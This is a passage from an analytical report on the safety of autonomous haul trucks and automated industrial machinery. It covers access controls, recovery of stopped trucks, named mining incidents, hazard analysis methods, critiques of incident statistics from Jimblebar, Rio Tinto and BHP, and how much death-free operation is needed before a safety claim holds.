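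In these cases, the brakes and lane controls did not keep the trucks where they belonged, and people were safe because none were nearby. That protection disappears when someone drives into the zone, and a driver who trusts the trucks to stop may take more risks there. In January 2018, the driver of a light vehicle failed to give way at an intersection and passed less than 10 metres from an autonomous truck, which had detected the vehicle and braked to a stop. Haight and Burgess-Limerick think the driver may have been relying on the truck to stop. They note that the same manoeuvre could plausibly have been fatal on a wet road.

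## Letting people in and recovering stopped machines

People enter an autonomous operating zone throughout the day to water the roads, clear spilled rock, survey the changing ground and maintain the machines. Someone also has to refuel the trucks, which drivers used to do. Haight and Burgess-Limerick heard that refuelling could endanger a person on foot if staff had not switched the truck to the right mode.

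Automation creates some of this work. Pascoe et al. (2023) interviewed 25 employees at a Western Australian mine for *From truck driver to systems engineer*, asking about the tasks that driverless trucks had left for people. These included clearing objects that the trucks had detected and calling trucks into the loading area. A water cart driver told Haight and Burgess-Limerick that the roads had become rougher since the trucks went driverless, and suggested varying the trucks' wheel tracks. Rougher roads need more grading, which brings more manned machines into the zone.

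People get closest to the machines when something goes wrong. The NSW Resources Regulator notes that remote operation moved operators away from some dangers but created new ones for maintenance workers, who have to walk up to a machine to diagnose a fault. Workers have to approach a stopped autonomous truck for the same reason, with the added danger that it may start moving again.

An intrusion happens when a person or vehicle enters the domain without the protections the rules require. Better gates can reduce intrusions, but most of the people in the mining incidents below had permission to be in the zone, so an operator also has to control what happens once people are inside.

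### Gates and locks

An access control is stronger the less it depends on people remembering, noticing or judging correctly. By that measure, the strongest is a physical barrier with an interlocked gate that stops the machines when someone opens it. Underground mines come closest to this. They usually keep all other vehicles and pedestrians out of the areas where semi-autonomous loaders run. Haight and Burgess-Limerick found no reports of injuries from these loaders and think that isolation is part of the reason. But when the Northparkes mine in Australia automated its loaders, staff could no longer enter or pass through the sections where the loaders were running, which affected many other tasks.

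Isolation can still fail if someone is already inside. Haight and Burgess-Limerick report incidents in which automated machines started up in an isolated area while people were still at another of its working faces. A gate that registers only its own opening and closing cannot show whether everyone has left. Factories often give a key or padlock to each person who enters, and nobody can restart the machines until everyone has returned theirs.

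An alarm on a gate is much weaker than an interlock. WorkSafeBC's *Worker seriously injured when struck by automated forklift* (2013) describes an accident at a concrete products factory in British Columbia. An alarm indicated that some trays of patio slabs were out of line, and a worker walked through an alarmed gate into the fenced area to fix the problem. The worker adjusted the tray, but before they could leave, an automated forklift bringing more slabs from the kiln struck the worker, causing serious crushing injuries.

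WorkSafeBC, the province's workplace safety agency, concluded that the accident would not have happened if the worker had followed the safety procedures. It also found that workers could easily ignore those procedures, and that nobody at the plant could recall anyone being disciplined for it. It gave an interlock that automatically shut down the equipment as an example of an adequate control. An interlock would have protected the worker whether or not the plant enforced its rules.

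A virtual lock closes an area in the control system so that autonomous machines will not enter it. Someone has to set the lock, and drivers at Jimblebar sometimes forgot, which left the area open. If the system instead closed an area as soon as a manned vehicle entered, and reopened it only on request, a driver who forgot to make the request would delay production but would not let an autonomous truck in.

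Ports combine software blocks with physical barriers. Hutchison Ports ECT Rotterdam's *Veiligheidshandboek*, the safety handbook for two automated terminals, explains how to use a raised work platform beside a stationary crane in the area where driverless vehicles run. Control room staff first block the area in software. An ECT vehicle then escorts the platform in, and the crew places trailers loaded with containers on both sides of it. The trailers would obstruct a vehicle even if staff had blocked the wrong area in the software.

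The handbook also has strict rules for the stacks where automated cranes store containers. At the Delta terminal, staff must take a stack and its crane completely out of use before most kinds of work. During a fault, however, technicians and the people who check refrigerated containers may work in a running stack if this creates no risk. The risk is then judged by people who are trying to get equipment working again, as the worker in British Columbia was. The handbook contains rules rather than incident reports, so it is not evidence of how well the rules work.

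### Escorts, screens and procedures

A vehicle without a site awareness system depends on its escort for protection and loses much of that protection if the escort stops working, as happened at Jimblebar when an escort vehicle broke down. Haight and Burgess-Limerick heard of a service vehicle that breached procedure by travelling through an autonomous zone with neither the system nor an escort. The trucks could have detected it only with their own sensors. The Department of Mines and Petroleum lists escorting among the situations that a mine should assess for risk, even though mines use it to reduce risk.

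A site awareness system reports the vehicle's position without any action by the driver, which arguably makes these reports a stronger control than an escort. The screen gives weaker protection, because the driver has to look at it and read it correctly while watching the road.

Procedures, such as permits, radio calls and rules about giving way, are the weakest control because they work only if people know and follow them. People at one new Australian coal mine told Haight and Burgess-Limerick that their greatest challenge had been the amount of training everyone on site needed to work around the trucks.

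Procedures also depend on the controllers who give permission to enter. Haight and Burgess-Limerick watched one controller who received a second radio call while still entering the first request into the software, and had to ask the caller to repeat it. They also quote Chirgwin, who observed several control rooms and found that some controllers went up to six hours without a break. A controller in that position has little time to check which trucks are near the person asking to come in.

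Regulators now assess these controls in their own right. NSW Resources Regulator's *Principal hazard* (2025) describes a programme for assessing mine roads and other vehicle areas. The programme covers three unwanted events, including a collision between autonomous and manned equipment, and the regulator has identified critical controls for each.

### Manned vehicles in a truck's path

Manned vehicles entering a truck's permission line made up the largest group in the Western Australian database, with 18 incidents and seven collisions. Several drivers were using the site awareness screen at the time.

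On 3 June 2019, a water cart drove into an intersection in front of an autonomous truck during a night shift. A light tower shining at the windscreen made it hard for the water cart's driver to see the intersection, so the driver checked the display for the trucks' locations. The driver misread the truck's location and stopped three metres from it.

On 15 January 2015, the driver of a light vehicle approaching an intersection saw an autonomous truck's lights and checked the screen for the truck's permission line. The line was not visible, so the driver decided to zoom out. The driver then saw the truck's headlights turning towards the light vehicle as both vehicles entered the intersection. Both braked and stopped 5 to 10 metres apart.

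In the first case, the driver relied on the screen because the view was poor. In the second, the driver had already seen the truck, and the screen was a distraction. The screen's position can make the distraction worse. In one near miss at a Y-shaped intersection, the screen was between the front seats, outside the driver's field of view. Moving the screen would help, but a driver would still have to search a map for the relevant truck while approaching an intersection. An audible warning that a truck was about to turn across the vehicle's path would require less of the driver.

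Dozers that clean up around excavators have a different problem, because the trucks' lanes can switch to their side of the excavator. Haight and Burgess-Limerick quote the Jimblebar study's finding that clean-up machines had the most recorded incidents. Dozer operators who were not watching their displays were surprised when the lanes switched. The database would record such a dozer as encroaching on a permission line, although the line may have moved onto the dozer.

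The near miss in January 2018, when a light vehicle passed within 10 metres of a braking truck, probably had another cause. The driver did not make an emergency call or report the incident, and the mine learned of it from the truck's recordings.

Haight and Burgess-Limerick suspect that the driver deliberately drove in front of the truck, because they find it hard to imagine anyone failing to notice it at that distance. They do not rule out an extreme lapse of attention, and the regulator's summary includes no explanation from the driver, so over-trust is only an inference, though a plausible one.

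Over-trust is difficult to train away because drivers who have seen the trucks stop many times have good reason to expect the next one to stop too, at least on a dry road. A near miss may even strengthen the belief, because the truck did stop. Drivers are also unlikely to report a risk they took on purpose. Mines could look for these cases without relying on drivers' reports by searching the trucks' recordings for hard stops near manned vehicles.

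### Wilpinjong, 2019

Wilpinjong is a coal mine near Mudgee in New South Wales that uses bulldozers to push away the rock covering the coal. At the time of the accident, semi-autonomous dozers worked back and forth in parallel strips called slots, and one operator in a trailer supervised up to four of them. A manned excavator worked behind the slots, at the foot of a rock face, clearing the ground that the dozers reversed onto. The excavator typically worked in one half of the area and the dozers in the other, and it built a windrow (a long mound of earth or rock) between itself and the slots.

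The NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019) describes what went wrong on 27 May 2019. A trainee was operating three dozers under the supervision of an experienced operator. After lunch, the excavator driver told them about the plan to clear loose rock from the face and then move south. Nobody discussed where each dozer was working. The driver thought all three had moved to the southern end, but one was still in slot 16, about 50 metres from the others.

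The driver started again at 1.30pm and worked southwards between the rock face and the windrow. About ten minutes later the excavator passed the end of the windrow, next to slot 16. The excavator was facing away from the slot, and piled-up dirt restricted the driver's view of the dozers.

The dozer reversed into the excavator and pushed it about 1.5 metres sideways into the rock face. The control system kept driving the dozer towards its programmed position, so it hit the excavator several more times. The dozer's tracks then began to slip, and after five seconds the control system registered a fault and stopped it. This was about 14 seconds after the first contact.

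The excavator driver had tried to call for help, but other radio traffic got in the way. By the time the driver reached the dozer operator on another channel, the dozer had stopped. The operator had been looking for a fault on a different machine. The driver was not hurt but needed help to get out because the collision had damaged the ladder. The collision could have been much worse, since the excavator's cab was at a similar height to the ripper box, the heavy steel assembly on the back of the dozer.

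The mine had two electronic boundaries around the area. The outer one raised an alarm when a suitably equipped vehicle crossed it, and the inner one stopped any semi-autonomous dozer that tried to leave. Neither boundary could prevent this collision, because the excavator and the dozer were both inside. The excavator did not have the dozers' positioning system, and a damaged sensor had disabled the other system that would have shown its location. The mine relied on the windrow, the driver's eyesight and conversations between the operators to keep the machines apart.

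The windrow behind slot 16 was visible at the start of the shift but was later missing or damaged, which inspections did not detect. The investigators considered the windrow an unreliable barrier because the dozers moved so often. There were at least five remote-controlled movements that day, an unusually high number.

Wilpinjong had also expanded the system without adding enough protection. The mine started with one semi-autonomous dozer in 2015 and had three in 2017 and four in 2018. In its risk assessment, the mine did not consider whether more dozers and more frequent movements called for additional controls. It did identify collision avoidance equipment for manned machines as an option, but decided that this was not reasonably practicable.

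Equipment installed after the collision now alerts the excavator driver when a dozer comes within 25 metres and stops the dozer automatically at 20 metres. A dozer also stops if the excavator enters the dozer's slot. Everyone who enters the area must carry a portable device that can stop all the semi-autonomous dozers within 400 metres, and manned machines must stay at least two slots away from an active one.

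These controls would probably have prevented the 2019 collision. However, the mine also decided it no longer needed windrows in the area. It now depends on positioning equipment in the excavator, the same kind of equipment that was out of order on the day of the accident. Staff check the new system before starting work, but a check does not help if the equipment fails during the shift. Keeping the windrows as a backup would have been safer, and the regulator advises mines to question the use of procedures where they could use hard barriers or engineering controls.

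### Stopped trucks that moved again

A person approaching a truck in exception mode may not realise that it can move again, because it can look much like a shut-down truck apart from its indicator lights.

The most serious published example happened at a Western Australian open pit on 29 December 2019. According to WorkSafe WA's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021), a trailer that provided wireless coverage failed and two autonomous trucks stopped. Staff believed the trucks had lost their connection and could not resume autonomous operation. They sent two operators to drive the trucks away and gave instructions to deactivate the vehicles in the area.

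The trucks were still connected. They had stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost their connection, and the control system was keeping the trucks out of the safety zones around those vehicles. When someone deactivated the last of those vehicles, its safety zone disappeared and the trucks were free to continue. They sounded their horns twice and started to move while the operators were trying to board. One operator got into the cab, braked and switched the truck to manual mode. The other stepped out of the way as the second truck drove past.

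The trucks moved because staff deactivated the vehicles during the recovery while the trucks were still in exception mode. This would have been harmless if the trucks had been suspended first. WorkSafe WA found that the operators had not noticed the mode lights and that people did not clearly understand what the trucks would do in each mode. Staff could also override functions designed as critical safety controls. Earlier communications problems may have made people less alert to the danger, because they were used to seeing stopped trucks.

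*Implications of an autonomous truck incident*, in Australia's Mining Monthly, describes another truck that restarted unexpectedly, at the Goonyella coal mine in Queensland. After communications failed, the driver of a manned excavator lowered its bucket to the ground and left the cab. The connection came back while the driver was returning. An autonomous truck already in position began reversing and hit the excavator before the driver could move the boom clear. Nobody was injured.

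Queensland's chief inspector of coal mines told Australia's Mining Monthly that the equipment had no defects. The state's mines inspectorate advised sites to review how they restart after communications outages. A mining union representative wanted a stricter rule barring vehicles from operating while a worker was on the ground in the area. That rule would have prevented both restarts. It would also stop the trucks more often, so a mine would have to decide how large "the area" should be.

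Recovering a stopped truck is still dangerous with a person driving it. In the October 2018 recovery collision, an autonomous truck had stopped on a ramp with a single lane for other autonomous trucks to pass. A worker drove it up the ramp into that lane before it started broadcasting its position, and could not see another truck coming from behind.

### Accidents in which nothing broke

Haight and Burgess-Limerick cite the October 2018 and December 2019 incidents as accidents in which every component worked as intended. In the 2018 case, the delay before the truck broadcast its position was normal during startup. The passing truck was in the lane available to it and could not stop in time when another truck moved in front of it. In the 2019 case, the trucks stopped near vehicles that had lost their connection, and they resumed when the safety zones were gone. The people involved lacked information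 about what the machines were doing or did not understand it.

When the communications trailer failed in 2019, the trucks stopped, as intended. They moved later, when staff removed the safety zones because of a mistaken belief about the trucks. Still, a truck shouldn't be able to drive off while someone is boarding it, and WorkSafe WA lists the trucks' failure to detect a person about to board as a contributory cause. This is a weakness in the design, which checking whether each part meets its specification would not reveal.

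Many conventional methods of hazard analysis are used to find this second kind of failure, in individual parts. In failure mode and effects analysis, for example, analysts consider how each component of a system could fail and what would follow. If they had analyzed the mine this way in 2019, they would probably have identified the loss of the trailer and recorded that the trucks would stop safely.

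System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the commands and actions that control the system. For each one, it asks whether harm could result if someone leaves it out, or carries it out at the wrong time, in the wrong order or for the wrong duration. For the incidents above, it could produce entries like these:

| Action | When it becomes dangerous |
|---|---|
| Deactivate a light vehicle near stopped trucks | While its safety zone is holding the trucks and people are beside them |
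| Resume operation after a communications outage | While someone is on foot near a truck |
| Drive a recovered truck away | Before it broadcasts its position, or while another truck is passing |
| Move the trucks' lanes to the other side of an excavator | While a dozer is working there |

None of these four entries requires a broken part. They are easy to write with hindsight. Before the event, analysts would have had to think of the same combinations among many others, but the method at least prompts analysts to consider them.

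Another method, Strategies Analysis for Enhancing Resilience (SAfER), focuses on how people decide what to do. Analysts consider whether someone might follow the procedure, copy what worked before, react to a cue, guess, or forget the task. They decide whether the design should encourage, prevent or tolerate each response. A team using this method on the virtual locks would have had to consider a driver who forgot to set one. It would also have had reason to ask what drivers learn from watching trucks stop for them every day.

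*Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, by Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues, compared STPA and SAfER with two traditional methods in three one-day workshops. Each workshop had eight or nine people from the mining industry, and one was on autonomous haulage. Participants found a conventional hazard identification exercise easy to use and the most useful for spotting threats, while SAfER had the highest overall effectiveness. Hassall and colleagues concluded that no single method was enough and suggested combining parts of several.

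The result supports using a systems-based method alongside the usual risk assessment, but not in place of it. The groups were small, and part of the comparison relies on participants' opinions after a short introduction to each method. The scenarios were hypothetical, so the workshops did not test whether any of the methods would have predicted a real accident.

### A procedure for recovering a truck

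Stopped machines are most safely recovered without anyone entering the zone. At ECT's Euromax terminal, control staff first try to reset or restart a stopped machine remotely, and workers may go in only with permission. WorkSafe WA suggests that mines consider moving stopped trucks by remote control or having them follow another vehicle. However, the person restarting a truck remotely may not be able to see who is near it, which the Department of Mines and Petroleum gives as an example of an autonomous mining risk. A controller therefore needs to know where everyone is before trying a restart.

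If a crew does have to go in, the incidents above suggest the following order:

1. Identify the mode. The controller checks the truck's mode in the control system and finds out why it stopped. The crew checks the indicator lights from a safe distance. If the two do not match, or the truck is in exception mode, the crew stays back.
2. Isolate the truck and the area. The controller suspends the truck so that it cannot resume by itself, and closes the surrounding lanes to other autonomous machines. Nobody deactivates a nearby vehicle, restores a connection or overrides a safety function until this is done.
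3. Confirm the isolation. The crew reads the truck's number and displayed mode back to the controller, who compares them with the control system. They also agree on who is in the area and who may release the truck.
4. Approach and take control. One person boards and switches the truck to manual mode. Before driving away, that person waits for the controller to confirm that the truck is broadcasting its position and that no other truck is about to pass.

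The lanes stay closed until the crew has left and the controller has accounted for everyone. If a machine starts without the "all clear", the Department of Mines and Petroleum treats this as a reportable incident, even if nobody is hurt.

People may be tempted to skip steps because a truck stopped on a ramp can hold up the traffic behind it. An interlock on the boarding ladder could suspend the truck when someone starts to climb. This would protect a person who misread the lights, but not someone standing in front of the truck.

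## Judging from the record whether failures were contained

When a driverless truck slides out of its lane and hits nobody, a mine operator can count that as a failure, because the truck left its assigned path, or as a success, because no people were nearby. Before widening a domain, an operator needs separate measures of whether the system failed less often than a manned one, whether its failures stayed inside the domain, and whether they hurt anyone.

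| Question | Measure that answers it | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Did the system fail less often? | Failures per hour worked, recorded the same way for both kinds of truck | Counting a stop that prevented a collision as a failure |
| Did its failures stay inside the domain? | Boundary breaches per hour worked, and how far the machine went | Taking a low collision rate as proof that machines stayed in place |
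| Did the failures spare people? | Injuries and deaths among everyone on the site, per hour worked | Counting only the people in or around the trucks |

Companies often publish near-miss rates, which do not fit neatly into any row. A near miss happens only when a truck and another vehicle come too close, so the rate depends on traffic as well as the trucks' behavior. A mine could halve the rate by halving its manned traffic, even if its trucks left their lanes as often as before.

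### Two sets of figures from Jimblebar

The most detailed comparison is Pascoe and colleagues' study of BHP's Jimblebar mine (*World Safety Journal*, 2022). They read 1,223 incident reports from the financial years 2014 to 2018, when the mine was changing from manned to driverless trucks. Of these, 998 involved a haul truck, 566 manned and 432 driverless. The manned trucks had 968 incidents per million hours driven and the driverless ones had 866, about a tenth fewer.

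Haight and Burgess-Limerick take a much larger improvement from the same study, a fall from 590 incidents per million hours to 51. The smaller figure compares the two kinds of truck over the whole period, while this one compares the first and last years for the whole site, counting both kinds of truck together. Anything else that changed at the mine could therefore have contributed to the fall. The count also covers every type of incident, including back injuries and ore tipped on the wrong pile, although Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite the fall as an example of autonomous trucks' lower collision risk.

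| Financial year | Incidents per million truck hours, whole site |
|---|---|
| 2014 | 589 |
| 2015 | 858 |
| 2016 | 724 |
| 2017 | 540 |
| 2018 | 51 |

The rate rose by almost half in the second year, and most of the overall fall came in the last year. Pascoe and colleagues attribute the improvement to more truck hours and fewer incidents, as automation removed some of the hazards of driving. They may be right, but a tenfold drop in one year could also come from a change in what staff recorded or how the hours were counted.

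The site's rates are also inconsistent. Pascoe and colleagues give an average of 921 incidents per million hours over the period, but the highest yearly rate was 858, and an average cannot be higher than that. The 921 figure fits the comparison between truck types, where the incident counts and rates imply about 585,000 manned hours and 499,000 driverless hours. Dividing the 998 incidents by that total gives 921 per million. The yearly rates must therefore have been calculated from more hours or fewer incidents. Pascoe and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy, and the 91% fall is weak evidence until someone does.

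The difference between 968 and 866 is more consistent but small. If the incidents were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from 21% below the manned rate to 1% above it, so the gap could be due to chance. The result also depends heavily on what counts as an incident. In 135 of the driverless cases, the system detected a possible collision with another machine. Without these cases, the driverless rate drops from 866 to about 595. It seems reasonable to leave them out, since a driver who slowed down for a water cart would rarely have filed a report.

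Filing practices could also distort the comparison in the other direction. Pascoe and colleagues at first searched only the health and safety records and could not find some truck incidents they had heard about. Staff had filed many of the driverless incidents as "financial". A company that counted only its safety records would have made its driverless trucks look better than they were.

Physical contact between machines is a firmer basis for comparison, because damage is harder to overlook and Pascoe and colleagues defined contact similarly for both kinds of truck. At this mine, manned trucks had 135 contacts with other machines and driverless trucks had 32, or about 231 and 64 per million hours. The driverless rate was 72% lower, a difference much too large to be chance. Part of the difference comes from loading, where excavators often struck the trays of manned trucks.

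### Lane breaches and injuries

It is harder to tell from the Jimblebar data whether failures stayed inside the domain. Driverless trucks breached their lanes 190 times, about once every 2,600 hours, and these breaches made up 44% of their incidents. At that rate, a truck working 6,000 hours a year would leave its lane roughly twice a year. Manned trucks have no equivalent figure because no control system was checking their position against a lane. The nearest is the 54 times they hit a road divider.

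The lane is only the innermost boundary. Further out, two driverless trucks went through windrows at dumps, compared with five manned trucks, and six driverless incidents involved virtual zones that were missing or that people had not applied properly. Pascoe and colleagues have no category for trucks leaving the autonomous operating zone, so such events may never have happened or may be counted among the lane breaches. To use the record as evidence of containment, an operator would need to know how many trucks left the zone and how far each truck travelled outside its lane.

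The injury figures are much clearer. The manned trucks had 136 driver injuries in the period, while the driverless trucks had three injuries, all to technicians. One hurt a shoulder lifting a refuelling hose, one was hurt when a truck's retarder (a braking device) engaged suddenly during testing, and one put a hand into a rotating lidar that looked stationary.

The three do not include the water cart driver who, according to WorkSafe WA, had minor injuries after the August 2014 collision at the same mine. Pascoe and colleagues gave each incident a single type, so they probably classed this one as a collision or as damage. Counting the driver raises the rate for driverless trucks to about 8 injuries per million hours, compared with 233 for manned trucks. The gap would still be very large even if several more injuries were recorded under other types.

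Most of the gap exists because the cabs are empty, and has little to do with how well the trucks drive. The common injuries were to drivers' backs, necks and shoulders, from heavy loading, long periods of sitting and rough roads.

A boundary has to protect the people still working near the trucks, and the data are less reassuring for them. Interactions with clean-up machines caused 66 of the incidents with driverless trucks but only three of those with manned trucks. Better recording probably explains some of the increase, but the rest would be a new danger for dozer and grader operators. The study also leaves out injuries to former truck drivers in other jobs, unless a haul truck was involved. A port's figures can have the same gap, as when injuries shifted to Auckland's manual yard.

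### The figures from Rio Tinto and BHP

Rio Tinto has reported a much larger difference than the one between truck types at Jimblebar. Its autonomous sites had about 0.27 collision near misses per million truck hours and its manual sites had 2.76, according to Haight and Burgess-Limerick. BHP reported 75% fewer collision incidents with autonomous trucks at Jimblebar than at its non-autonomous mines. Between the financial years 2018 and 2022, it also reported a 65% reduction in potentially fatal events across its Western Australian iron ore division, which it attributed partly to technology and automation.

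All three comparisons come from the companies, and other differences between the groups could explain some of the results.

About half of Rio Tinto's surface sites used autonomous haulage, and most of those were in Australia. Haight and Burgess-Limerick warn that Australian sites may differ systematically from the company's others. A comparison within the Pilbara would be fairer, but few manned trucks are left there. About 82% of Rio Tinto's trucks in the region were autonomous at the time, and the trade magazine Mine now puts the share at more than 90%.

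Roads and equipment may have improved at the same time as the trucks. Straightening intersections and widening ramps for driverless trucks would probably have made manned trucks safer too. BHP was also introducing an anti-collision programme for its surface vehicles, which could account for part of the 65% reduction. Jimblebar's autonomous haulage covered only one mine in the division.

Fewer people near the trucks would lower the near-miss rate as well. That distorts a comparison between the trucks' driving and human driving, but not a test of whether the whole arrangement protects people, because keeping them away is part of the arrangement. The distinction matters when a domain widens, because the number of people near the trucks may change even though the trucks drive the same way.

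Companies also decide for themselves what counts as a near miss. Jimblebar's 135 detections of possible collisions are about 271 per million driverless hours, a thousand times Rio Tinto's near-miss rate, so the two companies must be counting very different events. Rio Tinto's threshold is presumably high. At 0.27 near misses per million hours, a fleet would have only one or two in five million hours of work, so the tenfold gap could shrink considerably if managers classified two or three more events as near misses.

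Manned sites probably look safer in the record than they are. The NSW Resources Regulator (2023) told a collision avoidance forum that near misses were likely to be "significantly under-reported" to mine operators across all sectors. Autonomous trucks record near misses that a driver could keep quiet about, so their real advantage would be larger than the published one.

Changes in reporting over time can be just as misleading. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Vehicle interaction controls in NSW mines* (2023) found no meaningful reduction in reported incidents from year to year, and attributed this partly to operators reporting more near misses. A mine could become safer while its reported incidents rose. Anyone comparing Western Australian reports from before and after the new safety laws of March 2022 would first have to check that mines were still reporting the same kinds of events.

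These problems do not fully offset one another, but better roads alone are unlikely to explain a tenfold difference. BHP's 75% is also close to the 72% reduction in contacts in the Jimblebar incident reports, although the two figures use different comparison groups and are both based on the same mine. The reduction in collisions per truck hour is therefore probably real, but nobody outside the companies can estimate its size well.

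A mine that converts its whole fleet could provide better evidence. Hancock Iron Ore's Roy Hill mine finished converting 78 trucks to driverless operation in late 2025, according to Mine. The company could compare damaging collisions before and after the conversion, using the same definition for both periods, and then compare the change with that at a mine that kept its drivers over the same years. Outsiders could check the result if the company published the hours and the incident descriptions.

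### The record since 2021

The Western Australian incidents that Haight and Burgess-Limerick counted end in May 2021, and later evidence is scattered. In May 2025 the NSW Resources Regulator listed its critical controls for collisions involving autonomous equipment: mine design, separation of people from machines, collision avoidance, autonomous systems that suit their purpose, and proper isolation of machines. The list shows where the regulator expects serious accidents to come from, but not how many have happened.

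Two accidents in Chile in August 2025 closely resemble earlier Australian ones. According to Reuters' *Escondida mine union warns of self-driving truck accidents* (2025), a union at BHP's Escondida copper mine said an autonomous truck had collided with a shovel, the large machine that loads the trucks. Another truck had overturned the week before. The union reported no injuries. It has often criticised BHP and has gone on strike during contract negotiations, so it had a motive to publicise the accidents, though that is no reason to doubt they happened. The collision is more worrying because a shovel normally has an operator in its cab.

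In July 2026 a worker died at the Peak Downs coal mine in Queensland. Resources Safety & Health Queensland's *Fatal accident involving light vehicle at coal mine* (2026) describes a collision between a haul truck and a light vehicle on a haul road at about 4.38am. The truck reportedly reversed over the light vehicle with two workers inside, according to Xinhua's *1 worker dead, 1 seriously injured after vehicle crushed* (2026). The Mining and Energy Union's *Tragedy strikes at Peak Downs* (2026) identifies the worker who died as a passenger. The other worker went to hospital with life-threatening injuries.

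These early accounts do not establish whether the truck was autonomous, so the death should not count for or against autonomous haulage until investigators settle the question. The same applies to a death in the United States that month. *July 6, 2026 Fatality* (2026), an alert from the US mine safety regulator, MSHA, reports that a miner operating a haul truck died in a collision with another haul truck, but does not specify whether the other truck was autonomous. Deaths would be much easier to count if regulators recorded every vehicle's operating mode in their first notices.

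These notices and the incidents that Haight and Burgess-Limerick describe include no confirmed death from an autonomous haul truck, but this does not show that none has occurred. *Autonomous vehicles may become mainstream in mines before they do* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the Chinese company CiDi alone has more than 1,700 vehicles at about 30 quarries and coal mines, most of them in China. A fatal accident at a Chinese mine might never be counted internationally, because so few detailed incident descriptions are available outside Australia.

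Komatsu makes a broader claim. According to Skillings, it has commissioned more than 1,000 of its largest autonomous trucks and reports no "system-related" injuries. How much this shows depends heavily on what counts as "system-related", as it did with Fortescue's denial after the Christmas Creek collision. A manufacturer could blame an injury like the water cart driver's on the mine's road planning rather than the system, even though it happened because an autonomous truck and a person were using the same road.

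### How much operation a death-free record needs

Suppose, for the sake of argument, that no autonomous haul truck has killed anyone. How reassuring that is depends on how many hours the trucks have worked. If deaths occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in N hours is:

P(no deaths) = e^(−λN)

The probability falls to 5% when λN is about 3, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. If the true rate were higher than 3/N, there would therefore be less than a 5% chance of a record with no deaths. Statisticians call this the rule of three, which says that after N hours without an event, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/N. The rule also works for other kinds of trial, including checks on a sample of an AI agent's work.

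The table applies it to several fleets, assuming that each truck works 6,000 hours a year and that any death would have become known. The fleet sizes are as of July 2025, except at Jimblebar, where the hours come from the study.

| Operation without a death | Truck hours | Upper bound per million hours | Same bound, per year for 1,000 trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jimblebar's driverless trucks, 2014–2018 | 0.5 million | 6.0 | 36 deaths |
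| Australia's 1,024 trucks, one year | 6.1 million | 0.49 | 2.9 deaths |
| Australia's 1,024 trucks, five years | 31 million | 0.10 | 0.6 deaths |
| World's 3,832 trucks, one year | 23 million | 0.13 | 0.8 deaths |
| World's 3,832 trucks, five years | 115 million | 0.03 | 0.16 deaths |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower. But a record of no deaths at Jimblebar could not rule out a rate that would kill dozens of people a year in a large fleet. One mine's experience therefore cannot establish much about deaths, however carefully the mine keeps its records.

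To judge whether a bound is low enough, an operator needs to compare it with the rate for manned trucks. Pascoe and colleagues cite an official count of five fatal haul truck incidents in Western Australia between 2000 and 2012. If the state averaged 1,000 manned haul trucks over those 13 years, which is an assumption and not a published figure, the rate was about 0.4 fatal incidents a year per 1,000 trucks. Autonomous trucks would need about 7,800 truck-years, or 47 million hours, without a death before the upper bound fell to that level. Roy Hill's 78 trucks would take a century to accumulate them, the Australian fleet between seven and eight years, and the world fleet about two.

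The answer depends on the assumed number of manned trucks. The requirement would be 3,900 truck-years with 500 trucks and 15,600 with 2,000. The count of five incidents is also small, and could easily have been three or eight by chance. Allowing for this as well raises the figure for 1,000 trucks from 7,800 to about 10,700. If manned mining has become safer since 2012, autonomous trucks would have to do better still to match it.

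Australia's autonomous trucks have probably worked about 6,000 truck-years. This assumes that the national fleet grew at the world rate of 39% a year until 2022 and then steadily to its 2025 size, where it stayed. Even an Australian record with no deaths would therefore fall somewhat short of showing that autonomous trucks kill fewer people than manned ones. The world fleet has worked more truck-years, but the calculation requires evidence that there were no deaths, and nobody has published that evidence for much of the fleet.

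One confirmed death would not overturn the conclusion. It would raise the upper bound on the rate from about 3/N to 4.7/N, so the trucks would need a little over 50% more hours to support the same claim. If the Peak Downs truck proved to be autonomous, the circumstances would matter more than the effect on the rate. An operator would need to know how the light vehicle came to be behind the truck and which controls had failed to keep them apart.

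The rule also assumes that conditions stay the same. An hour on a road that only autonomous trucks use is not equivalent to an hour among manned trucks and contractors' vehicles, and an hour on old software may not be equivalent to one after an update. Pooling these hours gives a large N and a low bound, but the bound applies to an average of conditions that may not exist at any one mine.

### What the industrial record supports

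The record is good evidence that driverless haulage in a controlled mine injures far fewer truck drivers and reduces collisions. The evidence that the trucks fail less often overall is weak, and they regularly leave their lanes. Mines have contained the consequences of these failures mainly by keeping the cabs empty and limiting how many people are near the trucks. Windrows and emergency stops provide further protection.

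An operator can use this record to justify continuing under the same arrangements, or opening another mine with similar roads, training and traffic. It gives much weaker support for adding manned trucks to the same routes, because that would put drivers back near machines that still leave their lanes.

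## Widening the domain: tests, mixed traffic and commercial pressure

An operator can widen a restricted domain by adding area, conditions or people, or by reducing supervision. Each change takes the machines into situations that their earlier operating record covers poorly or not at all.

| Change | Example | What the old record leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| More area | Driverless carriers take over the rest of a container yard | New junctions, and more machines running at once |
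| More conditions | Trucks keep hauling in heavier rain | Braking on surfaces where the trucks used to stop work |
| More people | Manned trucks join the autonomous trucks' routes | How those drivers behave near the machines |
| Less supervision | The safety driver leaves the cab | Mistakes that the driver corrected in time |

A safety driver rides in an automated vehicle and takes over when it makes a mistake, so the vehicle's record reflects the performance of the machine and the driver together. Before removing the driver, the operator has to work out what would have happened without each intervention.

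A short calculation shows how quickly an old record can lose its value. If machines spend a share q of their hours in situations that are new to them, their overall failure rate is:

λ = (1 − q)λ₁ + qλ₂

where λ₁ is the rate in familiar situations and λ₂ the rate in new ones. Suppose a fleet has worked a million hours without a serious collision. By the rule of three, the upper bound on λ₁ is about 3 per million hours. The operator then opens a route where manned trucks merge from a side road, and merging takes up 5% of the hours. The old record puts no limit on λ₂. If λ₂ is 100 per million hours, merging adds 5 per million to the total, which is more than the whole of the old bound. To bring the bound on λ₂ itself down to 3, the fleet would need a million hours of merging, or 20 million hours of ordinary work.

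An operator can get evidence sooner by staging the new situation on a closed road, where it can run many merges in a day. This tests the machines well but is a weaker test of the human drivers, who are likely to be more careful when they know someone is watching.

It also helps to make one change at a time. If a mine admits manned trucks in the same month that it updates the software, its operators cannot easily tell which change caused a rise in emergency stops.

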